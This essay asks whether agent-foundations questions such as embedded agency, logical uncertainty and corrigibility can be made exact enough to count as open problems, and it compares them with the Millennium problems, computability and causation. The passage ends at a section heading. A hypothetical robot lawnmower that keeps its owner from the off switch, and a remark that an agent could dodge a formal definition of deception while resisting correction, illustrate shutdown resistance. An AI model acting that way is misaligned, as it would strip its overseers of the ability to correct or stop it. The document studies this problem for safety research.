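# Can open questions about agency be stated precisely enough to count as open problems?

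## What must a question have before mathematicians call it an open problem?

Agent foundations is a small field on the border of mathematics, computer science and philosophy. Its researchers want a theory of rational agents that explains what it is for a machine or a person to model the world, choose among actions and pursue a goal. Many of its questions go back to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Soares and Fallenstein (2014) set out fourteen "technical problems" in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*. They described the problems they had chosen as open, concrete and ready for immediate progress. Demski and Garrabrant cover many of the same topics in *Embedded Agents*, the first part of a survey series called "Embedded Agency", and list ten "open problems". Mathematicians use that phrase more strictly, so the field's central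 questions may not count as open problems in their sense.

One open question about agency is how an agent should reason about a world that contains it. Demski and Garrabrant begin by contrasting such an agent with a person playing a video game. The player is outside the game, sees it only through the screen and acts on it only through the controller. A clever enough player could hold the whole game in mind, and nothing in the game can act directly on the player's brain. Someone planning an ordinary week is part of the world they are planning for. Planning takes up some of Monday, tiredness makes the planning worse, and the planner's head has no room for a full model of a world that includes it. An embedded agent is an agent that is part of the world it models and acts on, and is smaller than that world.

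Another case is the probability that a reasoner should give to a mathematical claim it has not yet proved. A diner who glances at a long restaurant bill may be fairly sure, before adding it up, that the total is less than a hundred dollars. The prices already fix the total, so the diner lacks only the arithmetic. Standard probability theory cannot represent this state of mind, because it treats a reasoner as knowing every logical consequence of what it knows. Soares and Fallenstein use the example of a box that holds a Rube Goldberg machine, an elaborate contraption that drops a ball into one of two chutes. A reasoner can have the complete plan of the machine and still not know which chute the ball will drop into. Uncertainty of this kind, about statements that logic already settles but the reasoner has not worked out, is called logical uncertainty.

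The last question is how an agent could accept being corrected or shut down. Suppose a robot lawnmower earns a point for every square metre it mows. It earns less if its owner switches it off at noon, so a mower clever enough to plan around its owner would do better by keeping the owner away from the switch. Giving it points for being off creates the opposite problem, because it could then gain by provoking its owner into switching it off. The mower lacks what researchers call corrigibility, an agent's disposition to accept and not undermine correction or shutdown by its operators. Soares and Fallenstein describe a toy version, the shutdown problem, but concede that a formalization of the general notion "remains elusive".

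People in the field often describe it as pre-paradigmatic. The word comes from Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science who wrote *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). Kuhn held that scientists in a mature field share a paradigm, a stock of concepts, methods and model solutions from which they learn what a good answer looks like. Before a field has its first paradigm, rival schools each start again from the foundations, as students of light did before Newton. *Pre-paradigmatic*, a short text from the agent foundations group Dovetail, applies the word on the grounds that researchers roughly agree on which problems they care about but have no agreed concepts or methods for making progress on them.

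Kuhn's picture doesn't fit agent foundations exactly, though. In a dialogue about how paradigms form, Alex and Elizabeth point out that the field resembles mathematics more than physics, so no school will win by making a successful prediction. Alex, who works on the subject, expects a paradigm to arrive when someone publishes a framework that readers recognize as right, as engineers did with Claude Shannon's definition of information. Elizabeth asks whether the field is reducing anyone's confusion yet, and the answer is no.

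### Definitions and a test

A mathematician who calls something an open problem usually means an unanswered question whose terms are defined well enough that independent experts would agree on whether a proposed answer solves it. The twin prime conjecture, which holds that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers differ by two, is a plain case. Every word in it has a definition, and a proof or a refutation would end the matter. A question with defined terms and an agreed test for a solution is well-posed. (The French mathematician Jacques Hadamard gave that word a narrower sense for equations early in the twentieth century: an equation is well-posed if a solution exists, is unique and varies continuously with the starting data.)

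A recognized open problem normally also has a record of failed attempts, which shows newcomers that the obvious methods fall short, and an audience beyond the people who posed it. These are unwritten habits of the profession, but they explain the signs by which laypeople recognize a famous problem, such as a prize, a place on a list like the one David Hilbert drew up in 1900, and a long time unsolved. According to its *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2022), the Clay Mathematics Institute, an American foundation, chose the seven problems for its million-dollar prizes from "important classic questions that have resisted solution over the years".

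Those marks mean little without definitions and a test for solutions. A foundation cannot award a prize unless it can tell whether someone has won it, so the Clay Mathematics Institute considers only complete solutions to a problem as defined in its official description. A list is useful only if strangers understand each entry as the same task its writer had in mind. Age is the most misleading of the three marks. If people have attempted the same problem for ninety years and would have noticed a solution, we can conclude that the problem is hard. Philosophers have argued about free will for far longer, but one of them may have answered the question centuries ago, because the others have no agreed way to tell.

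In *Reflections on the Millennium Problems*, Trefethen writes that mathematics is the only discipline that can pose a problem and unambiguously solve it a century later. Fermat's Last Theorem was posed in 1637 and solved in 1994, and the Poincaré conjecture was posed in 1904 and solved in 2002. In both cases, mathematicians could tell that the problem was solved without asking Fermat or Poincaré what he had meant.

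Even a record of failures depends on a test. Soares and Fallenstein report that simple penalties for manipulating or deceiving the operators seem doomed, since an agent could avoid doing anything that met its designers' technical definition of "deception" while still resisting correction. If someone now proposes a subtler penalty, critics need a definition of deception they are willing to stand by to say whether it fails too, and the lack of such a definition was the original difficulty.

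### What the Navier–Stokes problem actually asks

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how liquids and gases flow, and one of Clay's seven problems concerns them. Put loosely, the question is whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly goes on moving smoothly for ever. The equations are

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = νΔu − ∇p + f,  ∇·u = 0

where u is the fluid's velocity at each point and moment, p is the pressure, ν is the viscosity (how thick the fluid is) and f is any outside force, such as stirring. The second equation rules out any change in the fluid's volume.

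In the official description, Fefferman (2022) replaces each loose word with an exact one. "Smooth" becomes infinitely differentiable. The fluid either fills the whole of three-dimensional space, in which case its total energy must stay below some fixed bound, or repeats itself in every direction like a wallpaper pattern, which rules out trouble at infinity. Fefferman then asks for a proof of any one of four statements:

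- (A) In the whole of space, with no outside force, every suitably well-behaved smooth start leads to a flow that stays smooth for all time.
- (B) The same holds for the repeating fluid.
- (C) In the whole of space, some smooth start and some smooth outside force allow no such flow.
- (D) The same breakdown happens for the repeating fluid.

He says he offers the choice to give solvers reasonable leeway while keeping the heart of the problem. This leeway matters more than it first appears to, because statements A and B concern a fluid with no external force acting on it, while C and D allow one. C is therefore not the negation of A, and both could logically be true.

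By 2026 mathematicians had made many attempts at the problem. According to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*, Jean Leray proved in 1934 that rough "weak" solutions to the fluid equations always exist, and mathematicians settled the two-dimensional case decades ago. In three dimensions the main quantity they can control is the total energy, which isn't enough to rule out a flow squeezing into ever smaller and faster whirls.

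On September 8, 2026, the AI company OpenAI announced a proof that smooth flow can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) came with a paper and a version in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks that each step of a proof follows from earlier ones. In the construction, a fluid starts at rest, a smooth force acts on it, and its speed grows without limit in a finite time. OpenAI matched the result to statements C and D in Fefferman's text, according to Raj, in *What is Navier-Stokes, the 90-year-old maths problem OpenAI says it solved?* Mathematicians could have argued for years over whether a breakdown under an applied force counts, but they could look up the answer in Fefferman's text. They could also see there that the case with no applied force was still open.

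Three months later the claim had wide but provisional acceptance. Hindustan Times quotes the Clay Institute as saying on September 11 that the problem had "apparently been settled" and promising an unhurried review. In October a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean proof and the written paper do not correspond, as Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and OpenAI replied that its models may have found two different proofs. In early December UA.News' *Clay Institute has not decided on $1m Riemann hypothesis prize*, drawing on BBC News, still rated human confidence in the Navier–Stokes result below confidence in a newer proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Port, in *Matemaatika kuulsaimaid miljonipreemiaid ei taha mitte keegi*, an Estonian commentary of the same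 week, notes that a prize can be awarded only after journal publication and a two-year wait. OpenAI has said that it does not intend to claim the money.

On November 20, the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge posted a 79-page paper claiming a breakdown in the unforced case, where no outside force acts. They had not yet released a file of numerical data needed for one key step, so outsiders could not yet check the whole argument.

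The exact statement mainly helped the people judging the work by letting them split the task. A computer can check that the code proves the sentence typed at the top of the file. People then have to confirm that this sentence is the official problem, which takes far less time than reading the proof. For example, Alpöge and Anthropic's AI model Claude produced 17 million lines of Lean for the Riemann hypothesis, a claim about where a certain function equals zero. Two bodies that look after Lean and its mathematical library certified both the statement and the proof, although no person had read the argument in full.

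If an AI system produced a thousand pages tomorrow in answer to the question "What is corrigible reasoning?", nobody would know what statement those pages were supposed to prove.

Plenty of mathematicians want more than this kind of checking. De Toffoli and Duede (2026), in *After Math*, argue that an answer, even a formally certified one, is not a solution until it comes with a proof that people can understand and use. Twenty-five Fields Medal winners, in a letter covered by The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field* (2026), called problem-solving "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. They may well be right about the purpose of mathematics, but everyone in that dispute knows what the question was, and agent foundations is short of questions that are this clear. De Toffoli and Duede also count developing new concepts as part of a mathematician's work,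 which bears directly on questions about agents.

### Proving, building and defining

Some mathematical problems, such as the Riemann hypothesis and the twin prime conjecture, are complete statements to be proved or refuted. Others require finding or building an object with listed properties, or showing that none exists. Half of another Clay problem is of this second kind. The solver must construct Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe most of the fundamental forces, as a mathematical object that meets strict conditions. OpenAI announced such a construction in October 2026. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, five physicists checked that the Lean code corresponded to the problem and said on November 10 that they were satisfied, though they did not claim to fully understand the written proof. The other half of the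 problem, about the masses of particles, remains open.

Mathematicians also have to find the right definitions, replacing a notion that seems clear enough in conversation with an exact concept. Most of the MIRI agenda belongs here, which is easy to overlook because the agenda sets its questions off from the text like textbook exercises. The first question in the entry on embedded agents is what, formally, the induction problem is that such an agent faces, so the problem has to be defined before it can be solved. The question in the entry on corrigibility is what sort of reasoning can reflect the fact that an agent is incomplete and potentially flawed in dangerous ways. Two other entries, on logical counterfactuals (what would follow if a program gave an output that it provably does not give) and on prior probabilities for logical sentences, use the word "satisfactory" where a mathematician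 would expect a list of conditions.

The entry closest to a construction task is about what Soares and Fallenstein call utility indifference. They ask whether anyone can write a utility function (a numerical score for outcomes) such that an agent maximizing it would switch its preferences on demand and have no incentive to cause or prevent the switch. This would be a mathematical question if it came with a definition of "incentive" and a model of the switch.

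How much a list of properties can change is clear from their discussion of logical priors, the probabilities that a reasoner gives to mathematical sentences before it has done any work on them. Soares and Fallenstein admit that it was not yet clear which properties are desirable in such a prior, or even possible. Marcus Hutter and colleagues did write down a desirable prior in 2013. In the same year Will Sawin and Abram Demski proved that no computation can approximate it. The outcome was negative, but it was a theorem, and it was available as soon as somebody had committed to a list. (Later work on logical induction took up the same question with a different list.)

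Definitions are harder to judge than conjectures because they can be poor but not false. Dovetail's *Deconfusion* describes researchers with strong intuitions that certain formal objects should be definable and have certain provable properties, and attributes their lack of success to continuing confusion about how to think about the matter. Alex similarly describes the work as starting from a concept one already has and looking for its formal characterization. Waiting for readers to feel that somebody has found the right definition is an unreliable test because, as Alex also notes, people can feel that their confusion has lifted when their beliefs make no sense.

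### Whether an exact version is faithful

In *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950), the philosopher Rudolf Carnap used the word "explication" for replacing a vague concept with an exact one, and he gave four criteria for doing it well. The new concept should be similar enough to the old one that people can use it in most of the same cases. It should be exact, with explicit rules for its use. It should be fruitful, which in mathematics means leading to many theorems. And it should be as simple as the other criteria permit. His example was the word "fish". Zoologists replaced an everyday concept that included whales with a narrower one that excludes them. The new concept fit ordinary speech less well, but zoologists accepted this because they could say far more that was true of all fish in the new sense.

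The Navier–Stokes problem meets these criteria well, but not perfectly. Statement C allows an outside force to stir the fluid, which will seem like a way round the problem to anyone who wanted to know whether a fluid can break down by itself. Fefferman judged that the heart of the problem would survive. A critic could reasonably disagree with that judgment, but could not dispute what C says.

A problem can also remain fruitful after it has lost the purpose that first made people care about it. Riemann's hypothesis began as a question about how far the count of prime numbers differs from a smooth estimate. Trefethen, writing before the proof claims of 2026, observed that computers had already checked more than twelve trillion zeros of Riemann's function, so a counterexample further out would change the count of primes by too little for computers of the time to detect. The problem had lost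 much of its original point but gained a large body of theory. Mathematicians might likewise enjoy working on an exact version of a question about agents for decades after it had stopped helping us understand whether a machine will let itself be switched off.

Experts can weigh similarity against fruitfulness differently, so they can apply Carnap's criteria correctly and still disagree about which definition is best. Strictly, then, "find the right definition of corrigibility" is not an open problem. A question that uses a proposed definition can be one, and Carnap's criteria help us judge whether it still addresses the original concern.

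Soares and Fallenstein explain their own standard through chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play the game, because no move follows necessarily from the position on the board. In 1950 Shannon described how a machine could play it perfectly in principle, by laying out every possible continuation as a tree and working backwards from the final positions. No computer can build the full tree, but programmers now knew what their shortcuts had to approximate. Soares and Fallenstein want a theory of this kind for agents, "even if it is too idealized to be directly implemented". A rough test is whether anyone could write a program that would solve the problem with unlimited computing power.

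Marcus Hutter's AIXI is a mathematical model of an ideal learning agent that stands outside its environment, as a video-game player stands outside the game. It considers every computable environment that fits its observations, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. No computer could run AIXI, but its formula fits in a few lines. Demski and Garrabrant write that they want to understand the embedded agent as well as AIXI lets them understand the player.

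When this standard is applied to questions about agents, it matters who gets the unlimited computing power. An embedded agent with unlimited power is no longer smaller than its world, so the difficulty we wanted to study disappears. A reasoner with unlimited power and the plan of the Rube Goldberg machine will trace the ball to its chute. In both cases the power has to go to the theorist who is working out what a limited agent ought to do, and the agent has to stay limited. The lawnmower is different because its designers lack a statement of what it should be trying to do, and extra computing power would only make it better at keeping its owner from the switch.

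## How have vague questions become exact ones before?

In the tenth of his 1900 list of problems, David Hilbert asked for a "process" for determining, in a finite number of steps, whether any given polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers. Single equations are often easy. For example, 6x + 10y = 15 has no solution, because the left side is always even and 15 is odd. Hilbert wanted one method that would work for every equation. In 1928 he and Wilhelm Ackermann posed what logicians call the decision problem, which asks for a similar method to decide whether any given formula of first-order logic (the logic of "and", "not", "all" and "some") is provable.

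Neither question came with a definition of "process" or "method", and at first nobody needed one. Logicians could already test any formula built only from words like "and", "or" and "not" by writing out every combination of true and false and checking the formula in each. Everyone who saw this agreed that it was a method. Hilbert and Ackermann expected somebody to find a method for all of first-order logic too, and people would have recognized it just as easily.

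A proof that no method exists, however, has to cover every possible method, including those nobody has thought of, so it requires knowing what counts as a method. Hilbert's tenth problem was therefore only partly an open problem in 1900, because experts would have agreed on a positive answer but had no way to agree on a negative one.

### What counts as a procedure?

*The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes the informal idea of a procedure with four conditions: the instructions are exact and finite in number, they lead to the result in a finite number of steps, a person could follow them with only pencil and paper, and following them takes no insight or ingenuity. The last condition is the troublesome one because it leaves insight undefined.

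In the mid-1930s the American logician Alonzo Church proposed replacing the vague idea of a calculable function with an exact one. He suggested that a function counts as calculable if it is "λ-definable", which means that its values come out of a certain process of repeatedly substituting symbols. He also offered a second definition, based on recursive functions, which Kurt Gödel and others had developed from the way mathematicians define addition and multiplication step by step. Church and his student Stephen Kleene proved that the two definitions cover exactly the same functions.

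Church wrote in a 1935 letter that Gödel thought the proposal to define calculability as λ-definability was "thoroughly unsatisfactory". Another logician, Emil Post, objected to Church's calling it a definition. Post considered it a working hypothesis about what humans can calculate, and he thought the word "definition" would blind people to the need to keep checking it.

In 1936, when a "computer" was a person who did sums by rote for a living, Alan Turing asked what such a person can do at a single moment. They can tell apart only a finite number of symbols, since marks that differ too little look the same. They can take in only a few squares of paper at a glance and be in only a finite number of "states of mind". At each step, the symbol they see and their state of mind determine what they write, which nearby square they move to and which state they go into next. A simple machine with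 a paper tape and a finite table of rules can do all of this, so Turing concluded that it can carry out any calculation that a person can carry out by rote.

Szabo, in *Human and Machine Computation*, attributes the persuasiveness of this argument to its direct study of the human calculator. Church conceded the point in a 1937 review, writing that Turing's version made the link with the ordinary idea immediately evident. Gödel accepted the identification only after seeing Turing's formulation, and later said that nobody who understood the question and knew Turing's definition could choose a different concept. Turing had also proved that his machines compute exactly the λ-definable functions.

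The definition made it possible to prove that the answer was no. Suppose a test could determine from any machine's program whether the machine will ever print a 0. In a modern version of Turing's argument, we build a machine that applies the test to its own program and prints a 0 exactly when the test predicts that it won't. The test is wrong about this machine, so no such test exists. Turing then showed how to write, for any machine, a logical formula that is provable if and only if the machine ever prints a 0. A method for the decision problem would therefore give us the impossible test, so no such method exists. Church had published the same answer a few months earlier, with a different proof. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hilbert and Ackermann cut their optimistic sentence from the 1938 edition of their book.

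The tenth problem was not solved until 1970. Martin Davis, Hilary Putnam and Julia Robinson proved much of the result, and Yuri Matiyasevich supplied the last step. Together they showed that for any set of whole numbers that a program can list one by one, there is a polynomial equation with one number left blank. The equation has a whole-number solution exactly when the number put in the blank belongs to the set. For some of these sets, no program can decide which numbers belong, so no program can decide which polynomial equations have whole-number solutions.

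### Why agreement between definitions is evidence

The equivalence proofs of the 1930s showed that three definitions of computability include and exclude exactly the same functions. This was a surprise, because the definitions seem to have little in common. One is based on substituting symbols, another on building up functions from arithmetic, and the third on watching a clerk at work. Similarly, if several people who had never met each drew the boundary of "the north of England" on a blank map, we would expect their lines to differ by fifty miles or so. If the lines matched to the yard, we would suspect that the region had had a sharp edge all along and that everyone had somehow been responding to it.

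Agreement between definitions is stronger evidence when people reached them independently. Church, Kleene and Gödel knew one another's work, so the match between λ-definability and recursion is weaker evidence than the match with Turing's definition, which he reached separately. Agreement alone also can't show that the definitions capture the concept we started with. Turing's analysis of the clerk was meant to show this fit, which Carnap called similarity to the original concept.

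The result is still not a theorem in the ordinary sense. It is easy to show that a person can do by rote whatever a Turing machine can, since the person can work through the machine's program. The converse would be false if someone found a calculation that people can do by rote and Turing's machines cannot. Post asked for this to be checked, and nobody has found such a calculation in ninety years.

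### Secrecy

Computability is not the only success. Cryptographers had wanted "secure" ciphers for centuries before Claude Shannon, in a paper of 1949, defined what he called perfect secrecy. A cipher has it if intercepting the encrypted text leaves an eavesdropper's probabilities for the message exactly where they were:

P(message | encrypted text) = P(message)

The definition is exact and close to what people meant, but it is hard to satisfy. If there are a thousand possible messages and only a hundred keys, an eavesdropper can try every key on the encrypted text and get at most a hundred candidate messages. That rules out at least nine hundred messages, so the cipher leaks information. Perfect secrecy needs at least as many keys as possible messages, which in practice means a fresh key as long as everything one will ever send.

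In 1982 Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali proposed a definition of security against eavesdroppers who have limited time. Under semantic security, anything that an efficient eavesdropper can work out about the message from the encrypted text, they could have worked out almost as well without it. This captures what users want but is awkward to check, because "anything" covers every possible fact about the message. They therefore gave a second definition in the form of a game. The attacker chooses two messages, receives an encryption of one of them and has to guess which. The cipher has indistinguishability if no efficient attacker does noticeably better than chance. Goldwasser and Micali proved that every cipher with indistinguishability is also semantically secure, and in 1988 Micali, Charles Rackoff and Robert Sloan proved the converse.

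The new definition also corrected the intuition that a public-key system is secure if nobody can decrypt without the private key. Anyone can encrypt in such a system, so if the same message always encrypts to the same text, an attacker who suspects that a vote is either "yes" or "no" can encrypt both words and compare the results with the encrypted vote. Any secure public-key cipher therefore has to include randomness. Cryptographers later added stronger definitions for attackers who can trick the recipient into decrypting texts. They now have a family of exact definitions of "secure", one for each kind of attacker, and seem content without the single vague one.

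### A famous problem that never became exact

Hilbert's sixth problem shows that mathematicians sometimes take up a question that is not exact. In his Paris lecture, Hilbert asked for a mathematical treatment of the axioms of physics. Kenig (2026) observes in *On particles and waves* that this could cover most of modern mathematical physics. The published version was narrower and named probability and mechanics as the first candidates. Andrey Kolmogorov gave axioms for probability in the 1930s. For mechanics, Hilbert pointed to the work of Ludwig Boltzmann and asked for a rigorous derivation of the laws of continuous matter from the behaviour of atoms.

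Boltzmann's equation of 1872 describes a gas statistically, by how many particles are at each place with each velocity. To derive it from Newton's laws, mathematicians let the number of particles N grow without limit while their diameter ε shrinks to zero, and the result depends on how fast each changes. According to Kenig, nobody could state this problem clearly until Harold Grad specified that Nε² should stay roughly constant, which keeps the rate of collisions fixed. The total volume of the particles is proportional to Nε³, so it falls to zero under Grad's rule, and the exact version of the problem is therefore about an extremely thin gas.

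In 1975 Oscar Lanford derived Boltzmann's equation for very short times. Longer times are harder because Boltzmann's reasoning requires colliding particles to have independent velocities, and particles that have already collided may collide again, when their velocities are no longer independent. In *Hilbert's sixth problem* (2025), Yu Deng, Zaher Hani and Xiao Ma addressed the whole derivation, from Newton's laws through Boltzmann's equation to the equations of fluids. They had first proved the step to Boltzmann's equation for particles in open space, which eventually disperse and stop colliding. They then extended the proof to a box, where repeated collisions become ever more likely, by showing that these collisions have a negligible effect on the statistics. Their derivation holds for as long as Boltzmann's equation has a well-behaved solution, which let them connect it to earlier work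 on the step to fluids.

This appears to settle at most part of the sixth problem. In its research award to Deng and Hani, the Clay Mathematics Institute credits the three with having "solved part of the problem" and describes the general question as essentially unsolved. The International Mathematical Union, in *Fields Medals 2026* (2026), cites Deng's work on "rarefied gases" and does not mention Hilbert. Kenig's tribute to Deng also limits the achievement to a thin gas of hard spheres, and notes that a more demanding programme would go from particles to fluids without using the Boltzmann equation in between. A critical note, *Comment on "Hilbert's Sixth Problem"* (2025), describes the result as a mathematical artifact and calls for a theory of gases and liquids of every density.

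These verdicts differ more in tone than in substance. The disagreement is mostly about how much Hilbert was asking for. The sixth problem was never an open problem by the standard used for the twin prime conjecture. It was a programme that benefited from Hilbert's reputation, and its value lay in the exact problems that people like Grad got out of it.

### Definitions that keep changing

For some concepts, people have proposed one exact definition after another without settling on any of them. Actual causation is the best documented case. It concerns what caused a particular event, such as whether David's smoking caused his cancer, rather than whether smoking causes cancer in general. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) starts from the "but-for" test used in law, under which A caused B if B would not have happened but for A. The test fails when a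 backup would have produced the same result. If Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's hits first, her throw broke the bottle, but it fails the test because Billy's rock would have broken the bottle anyway.

In 2001 Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl described such situations with variables and equations and applied the but-for test under altered circumstances. If Billy doesn't throw, the bottle breaks only if Suzy throws. Further conditions prevent the same method from counting Billy as a cause. The definition was exact, and two years later Mark Hopkins and Pearl found a counterexample.

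A prisoner dies if A loads B's gun and B shoots, or if C loads and shoots his own gun. In fact, A loads B's gun but B doesn't shoot, and C loads and shoots his own. C plainly caused the death. But the 2001 definition also counts A as a cause, even though nobody fired the gun A loaded, because it allows us to test A's role by supposing that B had shot and C had not. In that case, the prisoner would have died if A had loaded the gun and lived if A hadn't.

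Under Halpern and Pearl's 2005 revision, the death must still follow from A's act when we make only some of the imagined changes. If we remove C's shot and leave B as he was, the prisoner lives, so A is no longer a cause. More counterexamples followed. In one, a bodyguard puts an antidote in a cup of coffee that nobody has poisoned. Most people would deny that this caused the drinker to survive, but under the 2005 definition it did. In *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (2008), Halpern repaired what he called a serious defect by adding a theory of what normally happens, and also showed that a property claimed for the 2005 version did not hold. His 2015 version lets us hold other facts fixed as they actually were, but not imagine them different. It handles the gun and the antidote more simply, but must still consider normality in other cases.

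One of Halpern's examples suggests why the process doesn't end. A lamp has three switches, each with three positions, and lights up when at least two switches match. Two of them match and the third is set differently. The third switch is a cause of the light under the first two definitions but not under the 2015 one, and the 2015 verdict seems right. But the same equation also describes a lamp that lights up when at least one of the three positions is unused, and for that lamp Halpern thinks it reasonable to count the odd switch as a cause. Our judgments depend on the lamp's mechanism, which the equation leaves out. Adding variables to describe the mechanism changes the verdict. So when a definition gives a strange answer, we can blame either the definition or the model.

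Writing about actual causation in 2015, Halpern said he knew "no way to argue convincingly that a definition is the 'right' one". In 2025, *A Counterfactual Cause in Situation Calculus* still reported considerable disagreement and proposed another definition, and *Causality Without Causal Models* proposed a more abstract one. *Counterfactual Spaces* (2026) calls the problem ill-posed in full generality, because we must infer a cause from what we observed without being told how observations relate to what would happen if we intervened. Some philosophers now prefer to have several concepts of actual causation. The definitions proposed so far agree on simple but-for cases but disagree on the cases that made people want a definition, whereas the rival definitions of computation in the 1930s agreed on which functions are computable.

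Attempts to define intelligence exactly have been no more successful. In 2007 Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter published a collection of some seventy definitions by psychologists, AI researchers and dictionary-makers. They distilled these into one sentence, that intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and then into a formula that adds up an agent's performance across all computable environments, giving simpler ones more weight. An environment is simpler if a shorter program can produce it, and the length of that program depends on the programming language. The choice of language doesn't affect what is computable, but it can completely change the scores this formula gives. Jan Leike and Hutter proved in 2015 that for any computable way of behaving, there is a contrived language that gives it a score close to the maximum.

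### Will agency go the way of computation?

People who work on agent foundations often hope to define agency as precisely as Turing defined computation in 1936. In *Agent foundations*, Altair (2025) argues that computation doesn't depend on what a computer is made of, so once people had a good definition, they could make progress on important questions without checking each step against the world. He expects the same of agency. Archimedes could not have worked out the theory of computation, because nothing in his life would have led him to the right concepts. But Altair thinks people in Charles Babbage's time could have done it without inventing the transistor, and that researchers today have as much experience of agents as Turing had of computing.

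The longest reply to the post came from a self-described outsider who thought that comparing agency to computation assumed what it had to prove. Some intuitive concepts turned out to have a neat formal version and others didn't, and the comparison puts agency in the first group before anyone has the theory. Computation may be nearly unique. The commenter added that we hear about the elegant mathematics that later proved useful but not about the far larger amount that never did, so the famous cases are a poor guide to the odds of success.

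In a 1946 lecture at Princeton, Gödel described computability as the first interesting concept of its kind to get an absolute definition, one that doesn't depend on the formal language chosen. No one had found such a definition for provability or definability, and he called the exception a kind of miracle.

Another commenter answered with a list of concepts that began in thought alone, including Galileo's instantaneous velocity, Einstein's analysis of simultaneity, information theory and Turing's machines. This person argued that most experiments are also forgotten, and that a few successes this important can justify many failures. That is a good reason to let some people try, but it doesn't show that success is likely for agency, as the analogy was supposed to. The critic replied that the physical theories on the list survived because scientists later tested them, whereas someone who proves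 theorems about the wrong definition may never find out.

The exchange about feedback is where I think the critic overreaches — the 1930s logicians ran no experiments either.

The logicians who defined computability tested their definitions by proving that separate ones were equivalent and by looking for calculations that the definitions missed. Researchers on agency could do the same without a laboratory, by checking whether definitions of an agent that begin from different starting points pick out the same systems.

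Turing also started from an existing question. Altair had written that Turing wanted to understand computation in order to build better computers, but a commenter who had read Andrew Hodges's biography of Turing objected that his aim was to solve Hilbert's decision problem. If so, the precedent is less encouraging for agency, because logicians already knew what they needed a definition of a procedure for and could see at once that Turing's definition served that purpose.

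Other participants doubted that computation was the right comparison. One suggested the study of complex systems, where people can prove some neat results but have to observe or simulate much of the behaviour. Another suggested string theory, because early computer scientists could at least look forward to experiments. A different participant had predicted from the theory of ideal learners that language models would be reasonably good at predicting the output of random programs without extra training. This was apparently right, though the participant called the connection very loose.

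Altair replied that he constantly worries about whether his assumptions match reality, and that he will look for applications once he has a theory that makes strong claims. After a little over three years of work he did not have one yet, and he said he would not be surprised if it took a few more years.

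## Is there now an exact problem of logical uncertainty?

Work on logical uncertainty has got further than work on agency in general. Since 2016 it has had an exact definition and a proof that something satisfies it. It is less clear whether the definition answers the original question. We can test this with a single example, by asking what probability someone who hasn't worked out the 87,653rd digit of π should give to its being a 7.

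Most people would say there is a one in ten chance that a digit they haven't computed has a particular value. The digit isn't random, and anyone with a computer can find it in a moment, so that probability can only describe the person's ignorance. A theory of logical uncertainty has to explain why one in ten is a better answer than nine in ten. The explanation should also cover conjectures, the outputs of long computations and every other claim that logic already settles.

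In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) use this digit to show why ordinary probability theory doesn't help. Under its rules, if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. If the digit is a 7, the axioms of arithmetic prove it, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies that the digit is a 7, and we must be as sure of the second claim as of the first. If the digit is anything else, the same reasoning gives the claim that it is a 7 a probability of zero, so the rules never allow a probability of one in ten. The statistician I. J. Good had noticed the difficulty by 1950, and Leonard Savage complained in 1967 that anyone betting on a remote digit of π would have to compute it to comply with the theory.

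The usual defence of the rules makes the problem worse, because it excludes the sensible answer along with the silly ones. Bruno de Finetti argued that people whose probabilities break the rules will accept a Dutch book, a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. But a bookmaker who has looked up the digit can do this to anyone who hasn't. If the digit is a 3, he can charge them ten cents for a ticket that pays a dollar for a 7, and keep the money.

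### Why no program can be fully coherent

A computer could obey the rules for π by calculating every digit it was asked about. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) proves that no program can obey them for the whole of arithmetic. Here, probabilities are coherent if every theorem of Peano arithmetic (the standard axioms for whole numbers) has probability 1, and if the probability that one of two incompatible sentences is true is the sum of their probabilities.

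No program can calculate coherent probabilities for the sentences of arithmetic to any accuracy we like. Suppose one could. We list all the sentences and go through them in order. Either the first sentence or its negation has a probability above zero, so we run the program until it confirms this for one of them, and we keep that one. For each later sentence, we keep the sentence or its negation, whichever the program first confirms to have a positive probability together with what we have already kept. The sentences we keep never contradict one another, because a contradiction has probability zero, and they include every theorem, because the negation of a theorem also has probability zero. We would then have a program that decides every sentence of arithmetic consistently with the axioms, which Gödel's incompleteness theorem rules out.

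The conditions for coherence go back to the logician Haim Gaifman, who wrote them down in 1964 and added a requirement about generalizations. For example, Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Gaifman required its probability to equal the limit, as n grows, of the probability that its first n cases all hold. Mercier and colleagues show that in arithmetic this requirement removes all uncertainty. If the conjecture is true, a finite calculation proves each case, so each case has probability 1 and so does the conjecture. If it is false, some case can be refuted, so the conjecture has probability 0. The same argument extends step by step to arithmetical sentences of any complexity, so every truth must have probability 1 and every falsehood probability 0. Alfred Tarski had proved that no formula of arithmetic can pick out the arithmetical truths, so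 no program can compute these probabilities or even converge on them.

Gaifman's conditions describe someone who has finished thinking, and two philosophers loosened them to cover people who are still reasoning. In 1967 Ian Hacking proposed that an implication should constrain a person's probabilities only once the person knows about it. In 1983 Daniel Garber let people be unsure whether a theory implies a piece of evidence. He required only that someone who is certain of A, and certain that A implies B, also be certain of B. Garber wanted to explain how old evidence can support a new theory. For example, astronomers had known about Mercury's odd orbit long before Einstein, and they learned from him that general relativity implied it.

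Both proposals let us give the digit a probability of one in ten, but they also allow nine in ten, because neither restricts what people may believe before finding the relevant proofs.

### A market in mathematical claims

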